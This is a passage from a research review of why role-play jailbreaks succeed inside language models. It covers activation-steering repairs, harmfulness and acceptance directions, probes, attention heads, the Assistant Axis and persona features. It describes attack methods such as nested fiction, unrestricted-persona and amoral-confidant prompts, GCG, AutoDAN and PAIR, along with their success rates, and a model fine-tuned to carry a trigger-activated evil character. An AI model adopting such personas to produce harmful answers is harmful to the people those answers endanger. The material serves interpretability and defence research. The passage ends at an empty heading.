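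Comparing the four frames also gives some support to the lowered-recognition view. On AdvBench, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests most often under the historical case study frame (12.7 to 17.3%), which also had the highest retention (0.82 to 0.89). Under the threat-analysis and military frames, they refused at most 1.7%, and retention was 0.66 to 0.77. So the frames that prevented refusal most often also weakened the request contrast more. But retention follows the same order in Qwen3, which refused no framed requests, so the differences may come from the wording of the frames and have little to do with whether the model refuses.

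### Small groups and a shared reference

The comparison rests on few retained refusals. In Llama on AdvBench, the threat-analysis frame produced 453 reversals and 4 retained refusals, and the military frame produced 452 and 5. Qwen2.5 had no retained refusals under the threat-analysis frame. Qwen3 had none under any frame, so its scores cannot be used to test whether transfer varies with refusal.

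A difference in transfer could also come from the references instead of the framed activations, because each group has its own plain contrast r. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis with one reference per model and benchmark, computed from separate requests. They also tried leaving out frames with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained refusals. Transfer remained higher in the retained group in every version, by 0.22 to 0.45 with the common reference, and all 18 of the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

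However, the requirement of ten retained refusals limits the evidence to the historical and security-exercise frames for Llama and Qwen2.5, and to the historical frame for Gemma. The 18 intervals also come from overlapping requests, so they are not 18 independent confirmations of the result.

Framing reduced the contrast's length more than it changed its direction. For reversed requests on AdvBench with Qwen3's thinking mode off, the framed contrast at the request position had 0.88 to 0.99 of the length it had without the frame, and its cosine with the unframed contrast was about 0.82. At the response-start position, the length ratio was only 0.17 to 0.29 and the cosine was 0.29 to 0.53. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and frame that had both reversed and retained requests, the length ratio at the response-start position was lower for the reversed requests. The cosine was lower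 for them in 13 of the 20.

### Thinking mode, a larger model and machine-written frames

Even when Qwen3 wrote out a reasoning trace before answering, it still gave harmful answers to 91.6% of framed AdvBench requests and 88.6% of framed HarmBench requests. Refusal transfer was 0.072 on AdvBench and 0.009 on HarmBench. Retention on HarmBench was 0.868, almost the same as with thinking off.

On a smaller matched sample from HarmBench, harmful and harmless requests still produced different activations under the framing, so the near-zero transfer does not mean that the model had lost the distinction between them. At the response-start position, the framed contrast was 0.46 times as long as the plain contrast, and the cosine between the two was only 0.078, which puts the framed contrast almost at right angles to the plain one. It is unknown what this new axis represents.

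The response-start tokens come before the reasoning trace, so these scores leave out whatever the trace adds. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues found traces in which the model recognises a safety risk and then complies anyway.

A test on Llama 3.1 70B used the security-exercise frame and all 520 AdvBench requests. Harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and refusals fell from 95.0% to 64.8%. Among requests that went from refusal to a harmful answer, retention was 0.741 and transfer was 0.067. Among requests the model continued to refuse, retention was 0.784 and transfer was 0.174. These figures average over all layers, so they are not directly comparable with the table above. But the group of requests that the model continued to refuse is much larger than it usually was for the smaller models, and the transfer gap is still there.

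The researchers also tried prompts modelled on an automated method for generating role-play jailbreaks, to check whether the pattern depended on their own wording. They tested three candidates for each of 50 AdvBench requests. At least one candidate worked for 46 to 62% of requests, depending on the model. Where a candidate worked, retention was 0.88 to 0.94 and transfer 0.05 to 0.09, averaged over all layers. They give no scores for candidates that failed, so the contrast between the two positions also appears with other wording, but its link to refusal remains untested for these prompts.

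### Restoring refusal by editing activations

So far the evidence is correlational. To test whether the response-start activations affect the answer, Chowdhury and colleagues added back what the frame had removed. Their repair vector is the plain contrast minus the framed contrast at the response-start position:

r_repair = r − δ

In the worked example, the vector is (4, 0) − (0.4, 0.9) = (3.6, −0.9). The researchers multiplied the vector by a chosen strength, added it to every response-start token of a framed harmful prompt and let the model answer. They did not change the prompt's text.

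With the repair at its best layer and strength, Llama refused 100% of the framed requests in the reversed group, for all four frames and both benchmarks. Gemma's lowest rate in any frame was 75.7% and Qwen2.5's was 71.1%, and both reached 100% in at least one frame. The repair was far less consistent on Qwen3, where it raised refusal on AdvBench by 99.2 percentage points under the security-exercise frame but by only 0.2 points under the military frame. Removing the corresponding contrast from plain harmful prompts made the models refuse less often, so changing the response-start state can raise or lower refusal.

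These rates are optimistic because Chowdhury's team computed the repair vector from the same requests they used to pick the best layer and strength, then reported the best result from that search.

A stricter test on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 built a vector from one set of requests and evaluated it on another. The vector was the difference in response-start activations between a complete frame and a version with the same persona, task and rules that put the request last. Subtracting it at the response-start position raised refusal from 0.6% to 78.6%, while random vectors of the same length changed refusal by at most 1.2 points on average. Subtracting it at the last tokens of the request raised refusal by only 1.8 points, but this is weaker evidence that the position matters than it seems, because a vector computed at the response start may have no meaning at those tokens.

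The edit worked mostly through the structure behind ordinary refusal, which is consistent with the view that only refusal weakens. The researchers split the edit into a part along the plain response-start contrast and a part orthogonal to it. In a follow-up with fixed layers and strengths, the whole edit raised refusal by 42.5 points, and the part along the plain contrast alone raised it by 38.3.

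### The cost on harmless requests

If framing breaks the link between recognised harm and refusal, an edit that repairs the link should restore refusal for harmful requests without affecting harmless ones. Most of the edits were not that selective. In one experiment, the researchers took prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, and shifted the response-start activations towards the average for prompts without the scenario. The table shows the changes in percentage points on 258 AdvBench pairs not used to design the edits, averaged over two frames and two layers per model.

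| Model | Harmful requests: harmful answers | Harmful requests: refusals | Harmless requests: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

In Gemma, the edit increased refusal of harmless requests even more than refusal of harmful ones. It seems to push the model towards refusing in general, much as adding the 2024 refusal direction does. As in the toy example with two axes, we cannot identify the cause from such a push.

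In Llama, the edit's effect differed sharply between neighbouring layers, which the average does not show. At one layer, the edit cut harmful answers by 25 to 31 points while refusals of harmless requests rose by about one point or less. At the next layer, harmful answers fell by 71 to 91 points, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 66 to 67. A selective effect may therefore be possible at a modest strength, but Chowdhury and his co-authors describe their edits as ways to study the mechanism, not as defences.

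The harmless requests are a weak point of the study. The researchers did not independently validate them, and they excluded five AdvBench pairs in which the harmful and harmless versions were identical. Gemma also refused 18.1% of the plain harmless requests on AdvBench, against less than 2% for Llama and Qwen2.5. In the Llama experiments on attention heads, the automated judge labelled 31.4% of the replies to framed harmless requests as harmful before any edit. The frame may have pulled those replies towards unsafe content, or the judge may have mistaken defensive material for harmful content, but the data do not show which. If some of the harmless requests were in fact harmful, r and δ would both understate the contrast they are meant to measure.

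### Persona, scenario and instructions act together

Chowdhury and colleagues also split the frames into their three components and tested all eight combinations on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench pairs. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, plain requests produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding the persona alone raised this by 3.7 percentage points, the scenario alone by 5.4 and the closing instructions alone by 12.5. The complete frame produced harmful answers 80.2% of the time, compared with the roughly 35.5% expected if these effects added up.

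Most of the extra effect came from combining components. For instance, the scenario added 5.4 points to a plain request but 39.4 points to a request that already had the closing instructions. Those instructions come after the request, so they can lower transfer but not retention.

This makes it hard to attribute the effect to the persona specifically. An assigned profession did little by itself, but it added 31.2 points when combined with a scenario and 14.4 points when combined with both a scenario and instructions. In that last case, editing the activations to undo the persona's contribution had little effect in Llama and almost none in either Qwen model, but it lowered harmful answers in Gemma by 16.1 points.

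Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. Prompts that combined a persona with a scenario had almost the same refusal rate as prompts that combined a scenario with instructions (23.6% and 23.7%), but the first combination led to harmful answers in 50.5% of cases and the second in 65.8%.

In most of the models, only the plain prompts in the main comparison carried a system message. This message could strengthen the plain contrast at the response-start position, which would lower transfer even if the frame had no effect. The component experiment treated the system message the same way in every condition, and refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, so the system message does not explain the change in behaviour. It may still affect the retention and transfer scores, which come from the main comparison. Comparing reversed with retained requests avoids much of this problem because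 both groups have the same mismatch in system messages.

Gemma refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests in the main comparison but 98.8% in the component experiment, which used fewer requests, new replies and a different labelling step. This difference affects which requests count as reversed.

All the study's labels are automated. In the main procedure, a program searches each reply for typical refusal phrases and signs of procedural help, then GPT-5.1 judges the reply, and its label takes precedence. In the component experiment, 9,302 of 58,496 replies carried an uncertain label. The researchers calculated what would happen if every uncertain or unclassified label were wrong in the least favourable way. The scenario would still increase harmful answers when the instructions were present, and the instructions would still increase them when the scenario was present. But the sign of the interaction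 between them could change, so the claim that the components reinforce each other depends on the labels being roughly right, which is likely but unproven.

### Attention heads in Llama

The last set of experiments was designed to find the parts of the network that carry the frame's effect, using only Llama 3.1 8B, the security-exercise frame and AdvBench. An attention head is a component inside a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so heads at the response-start position could plausibly affect whether harm information reaches the answer.

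The researchers ran the same request with and without a component of the frame, then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in one run with those from the other at every response-start token. Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 with those from the prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points and raised refusal by 62.8 points on 258 held-out requests. Doing the same with two random groups of three heads from that layer raised harmful answers by 0.4 and 16.3 points. Doing it with a third random group, which included one of the selected heads, cut them by 37.2 points.

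For the closing instructions, the feed-forward part of layer 10, which transforms each token's activation separately, had the largest effect. Replacing its output with the output from the prompt without those instructions cut harmful answers by 33.3 points. Doing the same for three attention heads in layer 12 cut them by 29.5 points. Copying outputs in the opposite direction had smaller effects at all these sites, so none of them simply turns harmful answers on or off.

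These replacements were much more selective than the steering edits. Replacing the scenario heads' outputs restored refusal of harmful requests while raising refusal of harmless ones by only 0.4 points. This looks like better evidence that the model still separates harmful from harmless requests inside the role-play frame. But the replacement outputs came from a prompt containing the same request, so they could have contained the information that the request was harmful. The harmless replies were also a poor baseline, because the judge rated only 14.3% of them as useful even before the edit.

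Chowdhury's team then tested what the layer-15 heads respond to, including whether they distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Swapping head outputs between the two kinds of prompt changed harmful answers by 44 to 59 points on a set of 32 requests. But swapping them between two differently worded prompts for analysis also changed harmful answers, by −12.5 and +25.0 points. The heads respond to the instructions in some way, but the researchers could not identify a clear function for them.

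They also tested whether one component acts through a later one. If so, restoring the later component's original output should weaken the effect of editing the earlier one more than restoring an unrelated component nearby. In each test, restoring an unrelated component weakened the effect about as much or more. They conclude that the selected heads and feed-forward parts influence refusal, but leave open whether that influence passes through the contrast that refusal transfer measures.

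## The view that framing lowers how harmful the request appears to the model

Chowdhury and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests inside a frame, and that gap could remain even if the frame made every request look safer. On the lowered-recognition view, a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie. The model then answers it like any ordinary question, because little in its activations marks the request as one to decline. Since the model has not fully recognised the harm, that recognition does not conflict with the instruction to stay in character.

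### A harmfulness direction and 24 kinds of jailbreak

The main evidence for this view began with *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024), which studied Vicuna 13B, an open chat model that is easy to jailbreak. Ball et al. had ChatGPT rewrite 352 harmful questions as harmless ones, keeping most of the words and the sentence structure. Their harmfulness vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, taken at the last token of the instruction.

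They then computed the cosine similarity between this vector and the model's activations. It averaged 0.55 at the last instruction token for harmful questions asked plainly. It was usually much lower when the question was placed inside a successful jailbreak, and the most effective jailbreaks tended to lower it most.

The 24 jailbreak types included persona prompts, style rules, unusual output formats and garbled spelling. For each prompt, Ball and colleagues subtracted the activation on the plain question from the activation on the jailbroken version. They then applied principal component analysis to these shifts, which finds the few axes along which a set of vectors varies most. The shifts clustered by jailbreak type. Evil-persona prompts grouped together, near two types that the researchers call fictional, and the style and format prompts lay elsewhere.

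Different clusters could still share a mechanism. To test this, the researchers averaged the shifts for each jailbreak type into a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted that vector from Vicuna's activations while it answered prompts of another type that had previously succeeded. In most combinations, 0 to 15% of the jailbreaks still worked. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 40 to 100% still worked.

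Some types of jailbreak did not fit this pattern. Two kinds of garbled spelling brought the harmfulness score below zero but succeeded only 17 to 19% of the time, perhaps because Vicuna sometimes could not read the question. A request to write the answer as an encyclopedia article succeeded 67% of the time but lowered the score less than expected for that success rate. The 2024 paper therefore concluded that jailbreaks work through "diverse processes", and that lower perceived harmfulness accounts for most successes but not all.

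### From one model to seven

The conference version, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), has the same three authors, though Rimsky now publishes as Panickssery. It covers 26 jailbreak types and adds six models: Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and three Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Most of the analysis uses the Vicuna, Qwen and MPT models because few of the jailbreaks worked on Llama.

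Successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction in most models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The researchers found no clear relation between how much a jailbreak lowered the score and how often it succeeded.

A lower cosine with the harmfulness vector does not always mean that the activation has a smaller harmfulness component. Suppose the harmfulness vector points along the first axis and a plain request has the activation (4, 3, 0), which gives a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. If a frame adds unrelated content and moves the activation to (4, 3, 5), the cosine falls to 4/7.07 ≈ 0.57, although the first entry is still 4. A second result partly addresses this problem. In every model in that comparison except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors had moderately high negative cosines with the harmfulness vector. The jailbreaks had therefore moved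 the activations against the harmfulness direction, whereas adding content at right angles to it would not. However, the comparison did not put the harmless questions inside the same jailbreaks, so it does not show whether the frames make harmful requests look safer or shift any request that way.

The 2026 version also includes an experiment that bears on whether a jailbreak vector stops other jailbreaks because it contains a loss of perceived harm. If so, the vector should work less well without that part. Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from each vector and repeated the subtraction. The table gives the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

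| Model | Full jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

Except in MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness part made the vectors much less effective. What remained still stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector did, so part of their effect comes from something else. Each Llama row is based on only 37 to 50 prompts. The paper also gives the same mean and standard deviation for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B in the middle column, which may be a copying error.

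Based on this evidence, the researchers strengthened their conclusion. They now call the suppression of harmfulness "a central and predominantly shared mechanism" in almost all of the models, but still say it is not the only one.

The experiment would give the same result if the harmfulness vector acted on refusal directly. Adding the vector makes the models refuse harmless questions, as the 2024 refusal direction does, and the vector is computed from activations at the end of the prompt, which may already encode refusal. Ball and colleagues recognized this possibility and computed an alternative vector by averaging activations over all the instruction's tokens. The jailbreaks still lowered the score, but by less in every model except MPT 7B.

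### What the persona and fictional prompts did

Only some of these jailbreaks resemble role-play. In the 2024 tests on Vicuna 13B, three persona prompts succeeded 79 to 97% of the time, and all three substantially lowered the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction. One tells the model to give two replies, an ordinary one and one from an unrestricted mode. With this prompt, the score rose while Vicuna wrote the ordinary refusal and fell again when the unrestricted reply began. The score therefore varies with the text the model is writing as well as the request it has read.

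The two "fictional" types lowered the harmfulness score most in the 2026 version, but one of them succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 30% on Qwen. That prompt places the harmful question among several unrelated writing tasks and assigns no character or scene. Because a harmless task comes last, a low score on the final token may partly reflect the text just before it. For both reasons, the prompt's low score is weak evidence about the effect of fiction.

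The clearest case against the view is also a persona prompt, one that cast Qwen1.5 14B as an amoral confidant. It succeeded 96% of the time, though it lowered the score comparatively little. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise harm and still not refuse, either because its safety training did not cover that kind of prompt or because its tendency to follow instructions is stronger than its tendency to refuse. Both suggestions belong to the weakened-refusal view.

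These scores also come only from successful jailbreaks, so they don't show whether failed attempts of the same type lower the reading just as much. That comparison would be needed to link the drop to compliance.

### Distance from the harmless requests

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) compared the last layer's activations on the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar length and format. They reduced these activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis. In Llama 2 7B, the two dimensions captured about half of the total variation, and the difference between the harmful and harmless groups accounted for 86% of that half.

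The centres of the two groups define what they call the acceptance direction:

e = (c_harmless − c_harmful) / |c_harmless − c_harmful|

They then applied three automated attacks to 100 AdvBench requests and measured how far each group of prompts lay from the harmless centre along this direction. GCG appends an adversarial suffix, AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the average distance for failed attempts and the second is the average for successful ones.

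| Model | Plain request | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

In all nine comparisons on Llama models, successful attack prompts had moved further towards the harmless prompts than failed ones had. With PAIR on Gemma 7B, the failed prompts had moved further. Lin and colleagues attributed this to Gemma's weaker safety training, since its activations barely separated harmful and harmless prompts to begin with. They also optimised attacks to move prompts along the acceptance direction, which raised success rates in many cases but not consistently.

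The pattern holds only within a single attack. On Llama 2 7B, failed PAIR prompts lay closer to the harmless centre (37.5) than successful GCG prompts did (45.5), so no single distance separates successful prompts from failed ones. PAIR may also soften the request when rewriting it, which raises the same doubt as the persuasive rewrites that lowered Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score. Some averages rest on very few cases, as AutoDAN succeeded on 1 of the 100 requests for Llama 3 8B, and PAIR on 6 for each Llama 2 model.

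The acceptance direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, as r = (8, 8) did in the toy example, so movement along it is also consistent with the view that framing weakens refusal.

### Probes on seven attacks

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, gives the most detailed version of the view. They tested seven attacks on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. At every layer, they trained probes on the last token of 200 harmful AdvBench requests and 200 safe counterparts written by GPT-4. From about the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, the probes separated the two groups with nearly 99% accuracy. They then used the same probes to classify jailbreak prompts.

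An earlier version, in *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), described jailbreaks as distorting the model's "internal understanding of harmfulness". The later version uses the term "harmfulness perception" for the ability to separate harmful from safe input. It also cautions that accurate probes do not show that the model uses this separation when it refuses.

The probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, before the probes had reached full accuracy. The later layers therefore matter more, and there the results differed by attack. The probes classified DeepInception, which asks for a story whose characters write stories of their own, as safe at every layer of Llama 2 7B. They did the same for two attacks that hide the request in a table or in code. AutoDAN, whose example prompt assigns an unrestricted persona, was classified as safe in the early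 layers and harmful by the last layers. GPTFuzz, whose example casts the model as an assistant inside a simulation, ended near the boundary between safe and harmful.

The lowered-recognition view therefore fits nested fiction well in this model but fits the persona prompts poorly. He and colleagues report that the activations for some successful attacks stay close to the harmful cluster.

He and colleagues also interpreted the probes' directions by finding the words each direction makes more likely. Two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the harmful end. They take this to confirm that the directions represent safety, though such words express acceptance and refusal at least as directly as they express safety and harm.

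### Attention heads for accepting and refusing

To find the parts of the network behind these readings, He and colleagues gave every attention head and feed-forward layer a refusal score:

score = F(x) · W_refuse − F(x) · W_accept

Here F(x) is the component's output on prompt x, and the two W vectors convert this output into the model's preference for a refusing word and for an accepting word ("Sorry" and "Sure" in Llama 2 7B). A positive score means the component pushes the model towards refusal.

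Very few attention heads had much effect. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 contributed most to accepting safe ones. The researchers then scaled each head's activity so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful prompts and the acceptance head scores 1 on plain safe prompts. The table lists the attacks closest to role-play. It includes PAIR because that attack's example prompt casts the model as a film character.

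| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, acceptance head | Llama 2 7B, refusal head | Llama 3 8B, acceptance head | Llama 3 8B, refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, plain | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Harmful, plain | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| AutoDAN (unrestricted persona) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPTFuzz (simulated assistant) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
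| PAIR (film character) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Both heads behaved almost as they do on a safe prompt under nested fiction, but stayed much closer to their behaviour on a plain harmful prompt under the unrestricted persona. PAIR strongly activated both heads at once, which a single scale from harmful to harmless cannot describe. These results don't support the paper's summary that every attack suppresses refusal components and strengthens acceptance components. Nested fiction was less effective in Llama 2 13B and both Vicuna models, where the refusal head stayed at about 0.7 to 0.76.

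Across prompts, the probes' safe readings correlated with the combined change in the heads, with coefficients from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. He and colleagues read this as evidence that the heads' failure and the loss of perceived harm occur together. However, some correlation would be expected from the method, because the heads write into the same activations that the probes read, and the researchers chose the accepting and refusing words by decoding a probe's direction.

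### How the readings move while the model writes

He and colleagues also tracked the probes and heads token by token through whole answers. In their nested fiction example on Llama 2 7B, the readings looked like those for a safe prompt throughout. In their AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active at first, the probe readings indicated harm, and the model began by refusing. After some tokens, the refusal head weakened, the readings no longer indicated harm, and the model answered the request.

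Attacks of the second kind gave lower safe readings than attacks that drew an immediate answer, even when the heads had changed by the same amount. The researchers suggest that a model in this state starts to refuse because it still detects harm, and that this detection then fades. But once the model has started writing, its activations also reflect its own words, so the harmfulness reading could fall because the model switched to a compliant answer, rather than causing the switch.

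### Whether the signs of success carry over between attacks

If all jailbreaks worked by making requests look harmless, the features that predict success for some attacks should predict it for others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 methods. They used Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their probes read the final prompt token and predicted whether the model would give a harmful answer.

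When the test set contained the same methods as the training set, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, many of them non-linear.

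This seems to contradict the results of Ball and colleagues, whose jailbreak vectors worked across jailbreak types, but the two experiments measure different things. Subtracting a jailbreak vector can push a model towards refusal regardless of why the jailbreak worked, so success across types is weak evidence that different jailbreaks work for the same reason.

The failed transfer does not rule out a shared drop in perceived harm either. Success rates differed greatly between methods. On the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best, a persona prompt, more than 90%. A probe could therefore score well in training partly by recognising which method a prompt uses, which would not help it on a new method even if all the methods lowered perceived harm. Kirch and colleagues also trained their probes on success rather than harmfulness, and they say their probes may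 have missed universal features. Their result is evidence against a single, easily read signal of success.

### What the view predicts

The view predicts that a harmful request inside a role-play frame has a smaller projection onto a harmfulness direction than the same request asked plainly. If the frame comes before the request, the drop should appear in the projections of the request's own tokens. It should also be larger when the model complies than when the same frame fails. The distances Lin and colleagues report for automated attacks fit this view. Chowdhury and colleagues' retention scores for professional frames do not, unless those frames lowered the projections of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts.

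If this view is right, raising the model's harmfulness signal on the request, without directly changing its refusal signal, should make it refuse again. It should still answer harmless requests in character. The experiment that removed the harmfulness part from jailbreak vectors comes closest to testing this, but it edited a vector taken from the end of the prompt.

Another test is to put a request in a role-play frame and then ask the model whether answering it could cause harm. If the frame lowers harm recognition, the model should say "no" more often than it does for the plain request, and most often with the frames that best prevent refusal. If the frame only weakens refusal, the model should say "yes" about as often as it does for the plain request, even when it would have answered the request. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task showed that the harmfulness direction can change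 a model's answer to such a question, but they used it on requests without a role-play frame.

None of the four research groups put this question to their models. A "no" would also need a control, because a model playing a reckless character may deny any danger to stay in character. Asking the same character about an unrelated, obviously dangerous act would help distinguish this from lowered recognition. If the character calls that act dangerous but the framed request safe, lowered recognition becomes the more likely explanation.

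## The view that the persona adds a signal of its own

A model playing a reckless character may call a dangerous act safe because the character would. The persona-signal view explains compliance the same way, holding that the model answers a request as its character would, even if it still represents the request as harmful.

In the strict form of this view, the refusal signal stays high and the persona overrides it. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a sharp drop in that signal at the response-start position under successful frames, which is evidence against the strict form. In a looser form, the persona lowers the refusal signal, or even the harmfulness reading. It would then cause the changes that the other two views describe, and all three views could be partly right.

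### Directions for 275 characters

Lu and colleagues mapped how models represent the characters they can play. They wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each of 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hive minds. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each gave 1,200 answers per role.

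A judge model sorted the answers by whether they showed full, partial or no role-play. The researchers dropped the answers with no role-play and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the rest, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They then applied principal component analysis to these vectors. The first component separated fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, from evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It ordered the roles almost identically in the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant persona was close to the consultants' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from that end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end on the next nine components.

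The Assistant Axis is a difference in means:

a = μ_assistant − μ_roles

Here μ_assistant is the average activation when the model, speaking as itself, answers the same questions, and μ_roles is the average of the vectors for full role-play. A high projection onto a means that the model is answering much as it does by default.

The base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no chat training, gave nearly identical components when it processed the chat model's answers. A model therefore seems to learn the range of characters during pre-training, and chat training then places it near one end of that range.

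*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction to measure the effect of sparse autoencoder features. Steering some of these features moved a model between its assistant and role-play personas, and the shift appeared both in its text and in its position along the direction. The paper suggests that the difference between the assistant and a role-play character may rely on some of the same mechanisms as the difference between the assistant and a story. If so, a fictional scene could move a model away from its default persona even when the prompt assigns no character.

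### Harmful answers away from the assistant end

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Without steering, most pairs produced harmful answers. Adding the Assistant direction to the activations at every token significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers, and steering the other way raised it slightly.

The steered models rarely switched to refusing and usually redirected the question towards a harmless answer. When Llama was asked, in the role of an eco-extremist, how to disrupt polluting businesses, it described sabotage without steering and boycotts with it. Adding the 2024 refusal direction, by contrast, makes a model decline, so the Assistant direction seems to affect the aim of the model's answer as well as whether it answers.

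A second experiment measured the persona before any harmful question appeared. The first turn of each conversation assigned one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and the second turn asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Because the position was measured from the earlier answer, the harmful text cannot have produced it. Still, position on the axis accounts for only about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

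The character a model plays matters, as well as how far that character is from the assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible. This is a weaker claim than saying that refusal training fades with distance.

The axis also fits some role-play frames better than others. Analysts and consultants lie near the assistant end, yet Chowdhury and colleagues removed almost all refusals with professional frames, one of which cast the model as an analyst. Assigning a profession did little on its own in their experiment, so much of the effect of those frames probably comes from something other than distance along this axis.

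### Features for harmful characters

A direction for a specific bad character might track jailbreaks better than general distance from the assistant does. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* with an "evil" persona vector, a direction in activation space for malicious character. They compared replies to successful "persona-aligned" jailbreaks, worded to suit a malicious character, with replies to direct harmful requests that had failed. The average activation over the successful replies projected strongly onto the evil direction, while the activation for the failed requests stayed near the baseline.

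But Su and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model in this comparison, a version of Qwen2.5 14B, on health questions with answers written in a malicious character. Without fine-tuning, the same kind of jailbreak succeeded on 0% of 100 harmful requests for Qwen and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on the malicious character, it succeeded on 81% and 76%. In this setting, the framing activated a character the model had learned in training, which differs from a chat model taking up a role it has just been given.

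They also trained a version in which the evil character appears only after a trigger phrase. The projection rose only when the trigger was present, so the result depends on the active character and not just on fine-tuning. However, both comparisons are between harmful in-character replies and refusals, and the activations come from the replies themselves. They would differ somewhat along an evil direction even if the character had no effect on whether the model complied. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

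OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides evidence from a model without such fine-tuning, though the paper is mainly about why training on narrow bad advice can make a model behave badly in general. It identifies a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-4o that, in pre-training text, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In the ordinary chat model, this "toxic persona" feature also responds to jailbreak prompts, especially those that describe a transgressive character in detail. Its peak activation separated these character prompts from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93.

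These numbers describe only the prompts, not whether the model complied. The feature may also respond to a description of a toxic character whether or not the model adopts that character. Steering experiments give better evidence that such features can affect behaviour. Steering GPT-4o along the toxic persona feature made it answer ordinary questions like a cartoon villain. In Gemma 3 27B, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature that activates on attempts to put the assistant into an uncensored or evil mode. Steering the model along this feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time while the text stayed coherent, compared with a maximum of 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Adding the feature can therefore cause bad behaviour, but this does not show that persona jailbreaks need it to work.

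### A toxic concept and a jailbreak concept

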